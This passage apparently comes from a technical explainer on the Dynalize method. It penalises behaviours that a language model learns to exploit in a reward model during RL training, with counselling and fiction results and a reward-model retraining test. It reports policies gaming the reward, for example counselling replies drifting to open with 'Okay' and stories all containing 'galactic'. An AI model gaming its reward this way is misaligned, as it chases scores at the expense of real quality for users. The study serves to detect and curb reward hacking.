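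rₜ(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ Σⱼ hⱼ(x, y)

where r_RM is the reward model's score, and the sum covers the penalties active at that step. A language model acting as judge sets hⱼ to 1 if the response shows behaviour j and to 0 otherwise. The weight λ is 0.5, so a response that shows two penalised behaviours loses a full point.

The training algorithm is a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. In this invented group of four replies, the first triggers two penalties.

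| Reply | Reward model's score | Penalties | Reward | Advantage without penalties | Advantage with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 2 | 0.6 | +0.60 | −0.15 |
| B | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | +0.20 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.60 | −0.35 |

Reply A had the highest score, but training now makes it less likely. The reward model still ranks the other three replies, so the policy continues to learn from that ranking.

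If all four replies triggered the same penalty, each would lose 0.5, the mean would also fall by 0.5, and the advantages would not change, so a penalty works only while some replies avoid the behaviour. In the experiments, each group had 16 replies. If each reply had an independent 95% chance of showing a behaviour, all 16 would show it in 44% of groups, and the penalty would have no effect in those groups. A behaviour is therefore easier to remove if it is caught before it becomes universal.

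A larger language model, GLM 5.2, proposes new penalties. Every five steps it reads 32 outputs from the previous step, two from each of 16 groups, together with their scores and the current penalties. Each output is labelled by whether its advantage under the reward model was positive or negative. The proposer looks for faults in the outputs with positive advantages, because the reward model already discourages the others.

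A candidate penalty needs evidence from at least two groups. A second check discards it if an existing penalty already covers the behaviour, and at most one new penalty is added at a time. The proposer runs in the background. The judge is a smaller Qwen model because it has to check every training output.

This sampling favours behaviours that have already spread. Suppose the proposer always detects a behaviour when it appears in the sample, and that the behaviour occurs independently across outputs. If it occurs in 1% of outputs, it would turn up in two or more groups in only about 4% of reviews, compared with 47% of reviews if it occurs in 5% of outputs and 84% if it occurs in 10%. *RubricArmor* (2026) criticises dynamic rubrics for adapting only to behaviour that the policy has already produced, and instead simulates exploits before training. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation.

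Dynalize removes a penalty only when none of the outputs sampled at a step triggers it. If this rule covers the whole batch of 512, a behaviour that persists in 1% of outputs would be absent from fewer than 1% of batches, so its penalty would usually stay. At 0.1%, the behaviour would be absent from about 60% of batches, and Dynalize would soon drop the penalty. Removing penalties keeps the judge's list shorter, but a behaviour can then return unpunished until the proposer detects it again. In the fiction run, Dynalize added a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and had to add it again at step 45.

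### Results in counselling and creative writing

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on each task, with and without Dynalize. In the counselling task, the model wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the other, it wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on human preferences between stories.

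They measured quality with benchmarks that were not used in the reward. In MindEval, a counselling model talks to 50 simulated patients, and a language model grades each conversation from 1 to 6. EQ-Bench Creative Writing scores stories out of 100.

| Benchmark and training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Reward model's average score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
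| MindEval, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

On both tasks, training on the reward model alone gave higher reward-model scores but worse writing than Dynalize. The final Dynalize checkpoints also beat the best checkpoints from the other runs, so stopping those runs at their best point would still have given worse results. Dynalize's scores fell a little after their peak. The peak is the best of several noisy measurements, so some decline is expected, but the penalties may also have missed something.

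The behaviours were often trivial. When training used only the reward model, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Under Dynalize it grew in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered it. By the end of training with only the creative-writing reward model, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single reply that starts with "Okay" does no harm, but the reward model scored each reply separately, so it could not detect that the opening was becoming more common.

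Giving the reward model more of the conversation did not solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues ran a version in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and the reward model scored each one with the earlier replies as context. Without penalties, MindEval scores still rose and then fell, but with Dynalize they stayed high.

At the end of training, over 90% of counselling replies from the policy without penalties showed at least one of the behaviours Dynalize had discovered. They averaged more than four of these behaviours, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. This evidence has the same weakness as Qwen's count of clean passes, because the same judge applied the penalties and counted the behaviours. MindEval makes the case for Dynalize stronger, because it could have revealed that the policy had replaced the listed faults with others just as bad.

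MindEval is separate from the reward but not fully independent. Three of the five researchers helped create it, and GLM 5.2 served as simulated patient and grader as well as proposer. To check the grading, the researchers had two other language models score the same conversations. Dynalize's lead late in training was 0.46 and 0.64 points with these graders and 0.45 with GLM 5.2, so its advantage does not depend on using GLM 5.2 as the grader. The researchers report no such check for creative writing.

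Half of the gain on MindEval comes from one of its five criteria, which measures whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and formulas. Late in training, that score was 3.66 with Dynalize and 2.52 without it, while the score for clinical accuracy was only 0.19 higher with Dynalize. Dynalize mainly prevented formulaic writing, the main fault the reward model had encouraged. The two counselling scores in the table come from one training run each, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

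Baldo and colleagues don't report a comparison between fixed and updated penalties, which is also missing for the Qwen monitor. They could train a new policy with all 20 counselling penalties from the first step and never change the list. If that run did as well as Dynalize, the content of the list would matter more than when the penalties were added. If the policy found new exploits that the list did not cover, the case for continual updates would be stronger.

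### Retraining the reward model on the discovered behaviours

Dynalize identifies the behaviours that the policy exploited and collects examples of them, which researchers can also use to repair the reward model. Baldo and colleagues tested whether such a repair would make the penalties unnecessary.

New preference pairs came from counselling replies generated during training. The preferred reply in each pair triggered no penalties and scored above the 75th percentile under the original reward model. The rejected reply answered the same prompt but triggered at least one penalty. A new reward model was then trained on these roughly 15,000 pairs and the original 30,000 or so.

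The new reward model's accuracy on the reward-model test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original. As before, a policy trained against the reward model alone improved on MindEval at first and then got worse, while its reward kept rising. Adding Dynalize again led to better MindEval results than training on the reward model alone.

Accuracy barely changed, so the extra pairs did not damage the reward model's general performance. This does not show whether the pairs worked, because the test set measures how well the model predicts preferences overall and may contain few examples of the discovered behaviours. A more informative test would use held-out pairs in which only one reply shows a discovered behaviour, but Baldo and colleagues do not report one.

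The penalties that Dynalize discovered with the new reward model offer some indirect evidence that the retraining left part of the original problem in place. Several of the 15 new penalties closely match old ones, including those for asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words before a question, and offering a menu of possible answers. Baldo and colleagues nonetheless describe the new penalties as mostly different from the first set, and conclude that a policy will probably find other exploits once developers correct the known ones.

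One new penalty covers replies so short that they seem dismissive, such as a single "Night." Many of the first set of penalties were for padding and over-explanation. Training on pairs that favoured replies without those faults may have taught the reward model to overrate brevity, which the policy could then exploit. Baldo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The experiment is good evidence that retraining a reward model once on known exploits, using labels of this kind, does not make it safe to optimise against for 200 steps. It does not settle whether continual updates help, because the new reward model was frozen again when training resumed and so could not learn to penalise the very short replies the policy began to write. Cooper, by contrast, updates its reward model at every step.

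The labels may also have limited what the new reward model could learn. The original reward model helped choose which new replies were preferred, and no psychologist compared them, so any bias the proposer had not yet detected could pass into the new training data. Human judgements of the same replies might have corrected more of the model's errors, even in a single round.

A fairer test of updating would train three policies from the same starting point. The first would use Dynalize's penalties, the second a reward model retrained once, and the third a reward model retrained every few steps on newly discovered exploits. All three would need the same source of labels and an outside measure of quality. Retraining that often would take more work than adding a penalty, but it might help the reward model detect related faults that nobody had yet described.
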